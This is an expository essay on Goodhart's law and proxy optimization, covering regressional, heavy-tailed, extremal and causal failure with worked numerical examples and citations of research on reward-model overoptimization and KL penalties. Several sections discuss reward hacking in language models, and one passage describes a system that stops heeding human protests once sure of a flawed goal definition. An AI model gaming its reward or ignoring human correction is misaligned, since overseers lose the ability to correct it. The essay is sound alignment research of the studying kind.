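The raffle winner's correction depended on his prior. With a prior standard deviation of 100 instead of 3, he would have barely shrunk his estimates and would have taken a widget about 68% of the time, as before. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a lecture, accepts that the Bayesian method removes the curse but questions where the probability distributions come from. Its alternative, a form of worst-case treatment, is to set a value that would be good enough and look for the option that can tolerate the largest errors in the estimates and still reach it.

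In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional failure. The proof that disappointment averages zero uses the decision maker's own beliefs to compute the average, so if those beliefs are wrong, the disappointment can be systematic. Suppose the decision maker believes that the noise variance is 0.25 when it is really 1. He forecasts a value of 2.4 for every option that scores 3, but such options are worth 1.5 on average. If his model treats the noise variance as known, no amount of evidence will correct this error.

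Demski therefore asks for calibration, meaning that nobody could systematically improve the forecasts by moving them up or down according to their size. The forecasts in the example aren't calibrated, because anyone who kept records could improve them by multiplying each one by 0.625. A Bayesian learner can expect to become calibrated if one of the hypotheses in its prior is true, a condition called realizability. Demski doubts that this holds in practice, since the world is much more complicated than any model that an agent inside it can use. Stuart Armstrong, whose more optimistic view Demski was disputing, agreed that realizability is needed. He hopes to ensure it by defining the goal with an explicit procedure, so that the prior includes the right answer.

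I find Demski's condition more useful in practice, because practitioners can use records to test calibration but have no way to test whether a prior contains the truth.

Even so, records contain few extremely high forecasts. Someone with 10,000 past forecasts has only ten in the top thousandth, which is where strong selection picks from.

### Heavy-tailed noise

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, exp(λx) · P(error > x) grows without limit for every positive λ. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from a good option with a fairly large positive error, because a huge value of either one alone is much rarer. When the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is light-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error alone.

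*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several cases in which the error is independent of the goal. In one, G is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. If the smallest error is 0.01 and the density falls as the 3.5th power of the error's size, the average error is under 0.02 and the correlation between M and G is 0.999, so the proxy would pass almost any test under μ. The paper's formulas give the following results under selection.

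| Threshold on M | Options that pass | Average M | Average G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | All | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 1 in 150 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 4,900 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 in 230,000 | 2.9 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 1 in 36 million | 18 | 0.52 |

Moderate selection works very well, but extreme selection does little better than no selection. Even a perfect option needs an error of at least 10 to score 11. It is only 27% more likely to reach that score than a worthless option, so the threshold hardly distinguishes between them.

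El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the failure weak if the correlation between M and G among the selected options falls to zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further selection harmful. The failure in the example is strong. For errors with thicker tails than the normal, they suggest a rough rule of keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation under μ. With a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the example, the rule gives a minimum of about 5%, but the goal peaks when about 1.4% pass.

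The damage can also start only under much stricter selection. In one case where goal and error both follow power laws and the error has the thicker tail, selection turns harmful only when about one option in four million passes. A trial with a million options would have shown a proxy that kept improving. Normally distributed errors pose little risk. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the correlation remains useful until roughly one option in 5 × 10²¹ passes.

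An independent error cannot make the selected options worse on average than random draws from μ, however heavy its tail. An option of worth g passes a threshold T if its noise is at least T − g, so a better option is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. This holds even though the proxy error can grow without limit.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores usually add a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. If the reward model's error is sub-Gaussian, keeping the divergence small limits how much the error can rise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection disappears when the error is heavy-tailed.

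Their first theorem shows that if a quantity X is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, some other distribution gives X an arbitrarily high average with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Raising the probability that X exceeds a high threshold T to a/T, for some constant a, produces such a distribution. The average rises by about a or more, because that probability falls on values above T. The divergence is at most about (a/T) · log(1/P(X > T)), where P is the reference probability. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive multiple of T, so the divergence goes to zero as T increases.

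Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average error by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 increases the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the error were normal with standard deviation 1, increasing its average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats. A cap on the density ratio, such as the one a quantilizer imposes, would block both changes to the heavy-tailed error, since even the first makes errors above 1,000 ten million times as likely as before.

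The second theorem shows that the average of a light-tailed quantity can rise only a little when KL is small. So if the goal is light-tailed and the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, there are models with enormous rewards and almost no divergence that do no better on the goal than the original. A third theorem shows that a language model can behave this way, since it generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. None of the three theorems requires independence.

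They also don't show that training will find such a model. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that reward and divergence will more likely grow together when only a penalty applies. They are more worried about training that holds KL to a fixed target. The favorable result needs stronger assumptions. If error and goal are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal under the optimal model rises without bound as the penalty weakens.

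Penalties other than KL may do better. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, so the weight of an answer rises as a power of its reward instead of exponentially. This limits how large the reward can grow at a fixed divergence, for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones but not power laws. Capping the reward also works, but in a domain such as stock trading, where profits are heavy-tailed, it leaves the agent no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

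Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token strings with both models, and 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores for random strings could fit either a light or a heavy tail. Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for high-scoring strings. A model that produced the best string 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so the search found no way to reach a high average reward while staying close to Llama.

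This evidence is modest because both reward models are small by current standards and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Light-tailed scores also suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, because a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed goal can cancel out. The same caution applies to *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which uses the tail of each prompt's scores to choose between bold and cautious selection, since many high scores may reflect either many good answers or many large errors.

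### When the error depends on the goal

Independent heavy-tailed noise is probably not the main problem with reward models. Gao and colleagues trained small reward models to imitate a large one, which stood in for human judgment so that they could measure G directly. As they optimized harder against the small models, G rose and then fell. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce that fall, because the shrinkage factor is always positive. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise violates the formula's assumptions or another kind of failure is occurring.

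Kwa and colleagues found light tails, so they suspect dependence. Text that earns a large error may do so through features that people dislike. But they concede that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than theirs. If average G fell below its starting value under best-of-n, the fall would have to come from dependence, because independent noise can never cause that, whatever its tail.

Selection can fail when the error depends on the goal, even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, G is standard normal, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 for options with G between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. As the threshold rises, almost every option that passes is a mediocre one with a large positive error, and the expected goal approaches 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but the noisy options that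 pass a high threshold mostly have G near 1. If every option were equally noisy, the expected goal would rise without limit. So under strong selection, a proxy that is perfectly accurate about the best options can do worse than one that is noisy about everything. The raffle has the same structure, since its cheap prizes were also the noisy ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the expected value of the goal G falls without limit as selection increases. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of G, and only its tail changes, getting heavier as G falls. Someone who compared the mean and variance of the errors for good and bad options would find no difference.

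Some dependence is easy to handle. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* works out the case in which goal and error are jointly normal with covariance k. For large scores the shrinkage factor becomes

(Var(G) + k) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2k)

When G has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, a covariance of 0.25 between them lowers the factor from 0.8 to 0.71, and a covariance of −0.25 raises it to 1, so scores need no correction. The factor is always positive if G varies more than the error, but otherwise it can be zero or negative. For example, if the error's variance is 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the factor is −0.25, and the highest scorers are worse than average. But we can estimate the factor in all these cases from a sample of options with known G, so average-case treatment still works.

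The paper classifies outcomes by what happens to the expected goal as the threshold on M rises.

| Outcome | Expected goal | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Reaches its maximum, and M stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, independent light-tailed error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, though the correlation with M fades to zero | Normal goal and error, with the goal varying more |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Uniform goal, independent power-law error |
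| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Exponential goal, with the largest errors on the worst options |

"Strong" refers to a more severe failure here than it does in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper. Their power-law example, where the goal fell back to 0.5, counts as weak here. In the strong example, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent cases. One therefore can't use the weight of the tail to rank proxies by danger unless one also knows how the error depends on the goal.

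### Tests to pass before treating error as noise

Testing for dependence requires options whose goal value is known, some drawn from μ and others selected by the proxy at increasing strengths, up to the one planned. The average goal value should keep rising with the proxy score, along the line fitted under μ. The errors should also have similar means, spreads and largest values for good and bad options, and for each recognizable kind of option. If the kinds differ only in how noisy they are, it is enough to shrink each kind's scores according to its own noise.

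A plot of the logarithm of the share of errors above x against x can help show whether the tail is heavy. A curve that keeps flattening suggests a heavy tail, while a curve that is straight or bends downward suggests a light tail. The plot can't show errors too rare to appear in the sample, so harder selection also requires a reason to expect light tails and a deliberate search for high scores that finds no large errors.

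*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can know the tail in advance, because nobody can write the goal down as a function, and that the strong regime is a plausible default. The first claim goes too far. People can judge whether an answer is good without defining goodness, so a sample can reveal a heavy tail or a dependence. The claim does hold beyond the sample's range, where the sample can't rule out either one. The case for the default is weaker because it extrapolates from results proved for particular families of distributions.

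If the tail is the only problem, combining several measures may help, and a median is safer than an average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that averaging measures with independent errors reduces the variance but leaves a tail as heavy as the heaviest among them. The median of three such measures overstates the goal by more than x only when at least two of them do. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, this happens about three times in a million.

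An error that passes both tests needs only shrinkage and an average-case guarantee, with a second measure to check the result. If the error is independent but heavy-tailed, the scores can't be trusted, but selection by the proxy still does no worse on average than drawing from μ. Limiting the selection is then enough if an ordinary draw from μ would be acceptable. If the error is dependent and no fitted correction removes it, selection can do worse on average than drawing from μ. The user then needs a limit on the density ratio that keeps R · c tolerable, or a bound on the error of every option the optimizer can reach.

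## Extremal failure: optimizing beyond the tested range

Every test of whether error can be treated as noise uses options whose true value someone has checked. Strong optimization can find options that score higher than any of these, and the proxy may relate to the goal differently for those options. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. The proxy may rest on a simplified model that was accurate only near the data, or the relation between proxy and goal may itself change at extreme values. More data can often correct a simplified model, but if the relation itself changes, the only remedy may be to stop optimizing.

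### Drift and change of regime

Answer length shows how a simplified model can become inaccurate. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model will learn to favor length and will keep favoring it past the point where extra words help. Gao and colleagues saw optimized language models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Some invented numbers show how the error grows. Let L be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and let its quality be G = 6L − L², which peaks at 300 words and falls to zero at 600. The developer tests answers of 50 to 150 words and fits the straight line M = 1 + 4L. The proxy error is then

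M − G = (L − 1)²

In the tested range, the error is at most 0.25. It is 4 at 300 words and 25 at 600 words, so a worthless 600-word answer scores 25.

The error grows gradually: at 200 words it is 1, four times the largest error in the tested range, but quality is still rising. A developer who lengthens the answers in small steps and checks them at each step will therefore see that the line no longer fits before it does any harm.

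A regime change may come without such warning. For example, a scout could study thousands of ordinary tall players without learning how Robert Wadlow's disorder affected his legs.

The relation can also break when all the options are of one kind, as an example of Garrabrant's shows. Draw M and G from a joint normal distribution in which each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Then discard every pair for which M² + G² exceeds 25, so that the remaining options fill a disc of radius 5. Without the boundary, the expected goal value would be 0.8 times the score, however high the score. With it, no score can exceed 5, and an option can score 5 only if its goal value is 0. (Garrabrant writes n for the limit on M² + G² and puts the extreme point at a score of n, but it lies at the square root of n.)

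| Score M | Share of options scoring higher | Expected G without the boundary | Expected G in the disc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 in 800 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.65 | 1 in 14,000 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1 in 180,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 1 in 140 million | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | None | 4.0 | 0 |

In a trial of 1,000 options, the highest score would be about 3, and the goal would rise with the score as the correlation predicts. The expected goal value peaks at a score of about 3.65, then falls because the limit on what is possible outweighs the correlation. Random sampling rarely gets far past the peak, but an optimizer that constructs its options can go straight to the edge of the disc.

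### A rare output that wins

A reversal can occur without such extremes. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives an example of a language model with only three possible outputs. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that people happened to favor in the training data.

| Output | Frequency before optimization | Acceptability (G) | Spurious feature | Reward (M) |
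| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimization, average acceptability is 0.743, and the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88. But the third output has the highest reward, by 0.02. Gans considers training with a KL penalty. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the model comes to produce the third output every time, and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

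With enough draws, best-of-n also ends up selecting the third output almost every time. Average acceptability is 0.844 with four draws, which usually include the first output and seldom the third. It is already slightly below its starting value with 19 draws, and it falls to 0.47 with 100. Penalized training peaks slightly higher, at about 0.86, because it responds to the size of reward differences, and the third output's lead is tiny.

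A tester who drew 100 outputs would probably see the third one, but might not notice the danger, because it lowers the average acceptability by only 0.007. It would be better to sort the sample by reward and judge the top outputs, since an optimizer will select those.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this pattern by training small reward models to imitate a large one. The large model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The small ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against each small model, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the large model's score as G.

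They found that G followed a simple curve in each case. In the table, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, G is the gain over the original model's score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The formulas determine where G peaks and where it returns to zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted curve for G | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
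| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

With best-of-n, the gain falls to zero at twice the distance where it peaks, and with reinforcement learning, at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL divergence. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, to test a prediction made in advance, and report that their formulas predicted well.

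They also linked each term to a kind of Goodhart failure. The proxy's own score rose roughly in proportion to d, so they interpreted the gap between its slope and α as regressional loss. They attributed the β term, which bends the curve down, mostly to extremal failure. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which they interpreted as greater robustness.

The second attribution is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. In best-of-n, every candidate is an ordinary draw from the original model, so no answer was new in the sense of having probability zero under μ, though the best of 60,000 draws is very unusual. As the previous section showed, errors that depend on the goal can produce the same fall inside the tested distribution. The curves do establish that the decline can be smooth and predictable, which makes it easier to stop optimizing in time.

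It is harder to say where to stop. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a developer can infer little about a safe limit for one method from a safe limit for the other. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the true score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the proxy score. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out data withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size. If that is right, an ordinary average-case test would be more informative about extremal failure than the disc example suggests.

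These models are very small by 2026 standards, so their constants shouldn't be applied to current systems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the same general pattern in today's training, in which a high proxy score goes with real quality at first, but strong optimization then pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

### The geometry of early stopping

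Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation of why the goal rises first and falls later. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. In a small simulated world, the possible frequencies form a shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction an agent can move within that shape. The smaller the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's, the better the proxy.

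A two-dimensional case shows the mechanism. An agent spends shares x and y of its time on two activities, with x + y at most 1. The proxy is M = 2x + y and the goal is G = x + 2y, so the angle between them is about 37 degrees. The agent starts idle and always moves in the direction that raises M fastest. It first goes to x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, and G rises from 0 to 1.33. It then has no idle time left and can raise M only by moving time from the second activity to the first. It ends at x = 1 and y = 0, where M has risen from 1.67 to 2 and G has fallen to 1.

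If the angle is less than 90 degrees and the agent starts inside the shape, the first stretch always improves the goal. Each time the agent hits a side it has to turn, and after any turn the goal may start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues show that along a path of steepest ascent the proxy rises more and more slowly, so the path makes an ever larger angle with the proxy's direction, which makes failure more likely as optimization continues.

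The geometry also gives a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows only that the goal is within 37 degrees of the proxy. A step is certain not to reduce the goal only if its angle to the proxy is at most 90 − 37, or 53 degrees. The first stretch is at 0 degrees, which is within the limit, but the second is at 72 degrees, so the agent should stop before it. In this example, that is where G peaks. Later steps have still larger angles, so the agent has no reason to resume. Karwowski and colleagues prove that their early-stopping method avoids the fall in the goal, and a related method trains the agent for the least favorable reward among those within a given angle of the proxy.

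Stopping can give up real improvements. If the true goal were x alone, which is also within 37 degrees of the proxy, the second stretch would have raised it from 0.67 to 1. The rule gives up such possible gains to provide a worst-case guarantee over possible goals. That guarantee depends on the designer's bound on the angle. If the goal is further from the proxy than the designer believes, the rule can let the agent go too far.

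Karwowski and colleagues simulated a wide range of worlds and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. This percentage is weak evidence about real proxies, because they made their proxies by blending the true reward with an unrelated random one in varying proportions.

### When full optimization does harm

In the examples of the disc and the divided working day, the trouble starts when the optimizer reaches a limit and can raise the proxy further only by doing worse on the goal. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth looks for the conditions under which this must end badly. He starts from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the value of a state depends on several features and the proxy includes only some of them. Every feature requires resources, which are limited.

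Under these assumptions, maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. If any omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. It ends up filling journals with variations of the same paper, because making papers significant and original takes time and doesn't add to the number.

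That result doesn't yet show that the department is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a technical condition, compactness, under which optimization can become arbitrarily harmful if the omitted features can fall low enough. Neth objects that they might not be able to fall that low, and then we couldn't use the theorem to predict the actual outcome. The condition also excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail for such goals. He proposes two replacements.

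Minimal Balance holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never gives the best result, but it may still improve on the present.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually make things worse than they are today.

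In Neth's numerical example, the goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and a state is feasible if neither feature is negative and 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing x gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. If both features start at 3, Actual Balance holds and the total falls from 6 to 4.25. The total can first rise as high as 6.58, because the optimizer can use spare resources to raise x to 3.58 before it has to lower y. If both features start at 2, maximizing the proxy is better than doing nothing, because the total rises from 4 to 4.25.

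The same proxy can therefore help an organization in a poor state and damage one in a good state. The department can check for Actual Balance without a formula for its goal, by asking whether it would be worse off than it is now if it published as many papers as it could and none were significant. If so, it shouldn't maximize the count without limit. Neth's results describe only where optimization ends and don't show how soon the harm begins.

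### What a capable agent would need to know

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that understands its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. They compare it with an untrained agent, such as a robot running a random neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there, useless but too unskilled to do much damage. An extremely capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold V, set between the values of these two cases.

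Their main theorem gives the least information about the true goal that a proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V, v)

Here v is the average value of optimizing the best possible proxy that contains no information about the goal, plus half its standard deviation. KL(V, v) is the KL divergence between two coin flips whose chances of heads are V and v. The remaining quantity, p, is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome it tries for.

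The factor 1/p comes from having to plan for many contingencies. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group. The designer doesn't know which one when he fixes the proxy, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group. If the outcomes' values are independent, information the designer conveys about one group doesn't help with any other.

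Whether the requirement is out of reach depends on the values of V, v and p. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent that runs an energy grid, since describing one outcome might take terabytes. But the theorem gives a terabyte per contingency only if v is around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Optimizing an unrelated goal would then have to be almost perfectly worthless, which is a far stronger assumption than that it is unlikely to go well.

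The assumption that outcomes have independent values matters even more. Under it, an agent that learns how good one outcome is learns nothing about any other, however similar. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with equal value, but the clusters still have to be independent. People's preferences have much more structure. For example, someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. The theorem is best read as describing what happens when a proxy does not generalize to the outcomes that a capable agent can reach.

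They also prove a result in the other direction, called "Goldilocks' Law". An agent penalized for moving away from the best untrained policies can do better than those policies, even with a proxy that contains very little information, as long as some of those policies are really better than others. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but not how to find them or how large the gain will be.

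### Is rarity a defense?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded MIRI, believes that errors in a proxy are dangerous however rare they are. According to Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an agent that looks for high proxy values will tend to find places where the proxy exceeds the goal, because high values are especially common there. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the errors or want to exploit them. As the agent becomes more powerful, it searches more options and finds smaller flaws. Garrabrant has likewise argued that optimization amplifies flaws that would be negligible in ordinary use. On this view, a designer should treat an error in the proxy as a security engineer treats a vulnerability, even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

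The opposing view is that a cap on optimization, or fresh data from the new range, makes an average-case guarantee valid again.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we fix the strength of selection. If an overrated option makes up a share p of μ and outscores everything else, best-of-n seldom returns it when n is far below 1/p, but usually does once n reaches 1/p. Rarity therefore protects against weak selection but not strong selection. The remaining dispute is over whether a designer can keep selection weak enough without knowing how rare the worst errors are.

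Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the optimizer can reach the overrated options and those options outscore the ones that are really good. The second condition can fail, for example when goal and proxy are jointly normal and positively correlated, as Arbital acknowledges. Arbital also notes that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions for the curse. Neth's Actual Balance partly addresses this by identifying cases in which the proxy's maximum is certain to be worse than the present.

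A cap on optimization works if it limits the density ratio of every option, holds over repeated rounds of selection, and comes with a trustworthy bound on the average overestimate. The capped result must also be good enough that the system's owner isn't tempted to lift the cap. Yudkowsky doubts that caps can be made reliable, because the agent's search may find any loophole in the definition of mild optimization, but he allows that a version that works most of the time could prevent a lot of damage.

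His worry applies most when the agent itself works out how to satisfy the definition. It applies less to best-of-n or a quantilizer, because the way these procedures draw their options limits how hard they optimize. That limit is a worst-case guarantee about the optimizer, which is usually much easier to obtain than one about the proxy because the designer builds the optimizer and can inspect it.

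Some hope that a system could instead cap itself by avoiding options where it is unsure of the goal, but Arbital argues that the system may become sure while its definition of the goal is still wrong. Suppose the designers define human values by reference to the human brain, but get the definition wrong. An immature system is unsure what the definition implies, so it listens when people protest. A more advanced system studies the brain, concludes that giving people heroin best satisfies the definition, and has no further reason to listen. This only happens if the system resolves its uncertainty by learning more about the world without correcting the definition, but a system with a fixed definition has no way to correct it.

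Fresh data can make such corrections. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by supposing that a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each. If each round follows the fitted curve for reinforcement learning, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The new term, βd log k, offsets the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal failure and leaves the regressional part unchanged. If the formula held exactly, four rounds would multiply both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs by four. They warn that the formula must break down for large k, and they didn't test it. Each round also needs enough data, since reward models in their setup did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

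Fresh data can restore the guarantee only if people can recognize bad results in the new range soon enough to act on them. Recognizing bad results is hardest when the proxy is used because nobody can observe the goal. Neth points out that the effects may also be delayed, or that something other than the optimization may be making things worse. Even with good data, retraining may not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that as a model and its evaluator adapt to each other, they may come to share blind spots. If they do, the evaluator's reports of improvement are not evidence of progress toward the goal, and someone has to check the outputs independently.

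How much new data helps also depends on the type of extremal failure. In the answer-length example, a few judged answers of 300 to 600 words would be enough to fit the right curve, which the developer could then optimize fully. In the disc example, new data would show that the goal falls at scores above 3.65, but no proxy could make an option with a score of 5 worth anything. The developer can only stop near the peak or measure the goal another way.

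People often optimize hard against one another without any proof about the worst case. This usually works, partly because most failures between people are limited and leave time to respond. Failures of many proxies are also limited and leave time to respond. If people can judge the results and undo the bad ones, it makes sense to rely on an average-case guarantee throughout and increase optimization in small steps, with a cap at each step and new tests before the next.

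This procedure fails if the first serious error is irreversible, because the data that would reveal it arrive too late. It also fails if the optimizer can jump past the tested range in a single step, since no finite density ratio then covers the options it may choose. In both cases the designer needs a bound on the error of every option the optimizer can reach, or must prevent it from reaching untested options.

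## Causal failure: acting on the proxy instead of selecting by it

An optimizer restricted to tested options can still fail if it can change those options. Suppose a school's records show that students who attend more classes learn more. If the school picks the students with the best attendance for an advanced course, it will mostly get good students. But forcing everyone to attend may not improve learning, because the students who would have stayed away may sleep or disrupt the class, as Manheim points out in *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023).

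### Selecting a value and setting it

Let X be a student's motivation, M his attendance and G what he learns, each measured as a distance from the average. Motivation drives the other two:

M = X + noise
G = X + noise

Motivation X and the two noise terms are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Attendance M then has variance 2 and covariance 1 with learning G, so the shrinkage factor is 1/2. Students who score 4 on attendance have an expected G of 2. If the school instead picks students at random and makes them attend until M is 4, their motivation still averages 0, and so does their learning.

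The school cannot detect this problem from its records, because the same policy can succeed at one school and fail at another with identical records. Suppose that attendance does cause learning, with G = M/2 plus noise of variance 1.5, and that M again has a variance of 2. The joint distribution of M and G is exactly the same as before, but setting M to 4 now raises expected learning to 2.

### Three places to intervene

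Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by what the intervention changes.

A policy may change a cause that the measure and the goal share. If the school could raise every student's motivation to 2, attendance and learning would both average 2, so the policy would work. But attendance would no longer show which students learned more, because the remaining differences in it would be pure noise, and its correlation with learning would fall from 0.5 to 0. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests whose scores correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests. A teacher who trains everyone in that skill will probably weaken the correlation. The weaker correlation does harm when someone keeps using the measure to select.

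In the second case, the intervention changes an intermediate step between goal and measure. Learning leads to correct homework, which leads to good marks. A teacher who hands out the answers raises the marks without increasing learning. Suppose G has a variance of 2, as before, and each of the two links adds noise with a variance of 1. Selecting students with a mark of 4 then gives an expected G of 2, while handing out enough answers to bring the average mark to 4 leaves the average G at 0.

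The third case is manipulation of the measure itself, as when the teacher simply changes the marks. If he changes only some of them, they keep part of their value. (If he changes them to impress his superiors, the failure is adversarial.)

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* traces all Goodhart problems to misunderstanding how the intervention, the goal and the measurement affect one another. Someone who understood all of that could, in principle, work out the best intervention. But Manheim and Garrabrant note that an action can break a relationship even when the person acting understood it well. A teacher who changes marks, for example, knows what causes them. Misunderstanding the causes also does little harm to someone who only selects. The school that picks good attenders does just as well if it wrongly believes that attendance produces learning.

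### Measuring the right average

The school's average was accurate for students who chose how often to attend, but the policy removes that choice and so produces a different distribution. No limit on the density ratio helps, because students without that choice never occurred under μ.

The natural remedy is to measure the average under the distribution that the policy creates. Suppose the school picks 200 students, makes a random half of them attend, and later tests what all of them have learned. In the shared-cause model, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 0.2. The gain predicted from the records was 2 and the measured gain will be close to 0, so even this small trial is enough to distinguish them. The trial has to measure learning, because the policy would look like a complete success if only attendance were recorded.

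The school could avoid the mistake without a trial if it had a good measure of motivation. A regression of learning on both motivation and attendance would give attendance a coefficient of zero, as long as the school had left out no other shared cause. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, find that learning from data without accounting for its causal structure leads to misalignment between proxy and goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain, and holds that the only protection is to get counterfactuals right, meaning what would happen if one acted differently. It adds that a Bayesian learner has little assurance of doing so unless the truth is among its hypotheses. A randomized trial does not need the right hypothesis.

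Either way, the result is a new average-case guarantee, which is enough for many policies. Like other average-case guarantees, it is weak against rare harms, which a small trial will probably miss.

Trials can also end too soon. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) warns that perverse effects may become obvious only after long delays. His example is a regulator who kills birds because they eat crops, without considering that the birds also eat other pests. A trial that ended at the first harvest might well have made killing the birds look beneficial.

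Effects can also change with scale. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. A few windmills hardly affect the wind, but many in one area can slow it enough to invalidate the model. A trial of three windmills would therefore be accurate at that scale but might not predict the results of building three hundred. Expanding in steps and measuring again at each one addresses this problem, provided the effect appears gradually and the builder can stop.

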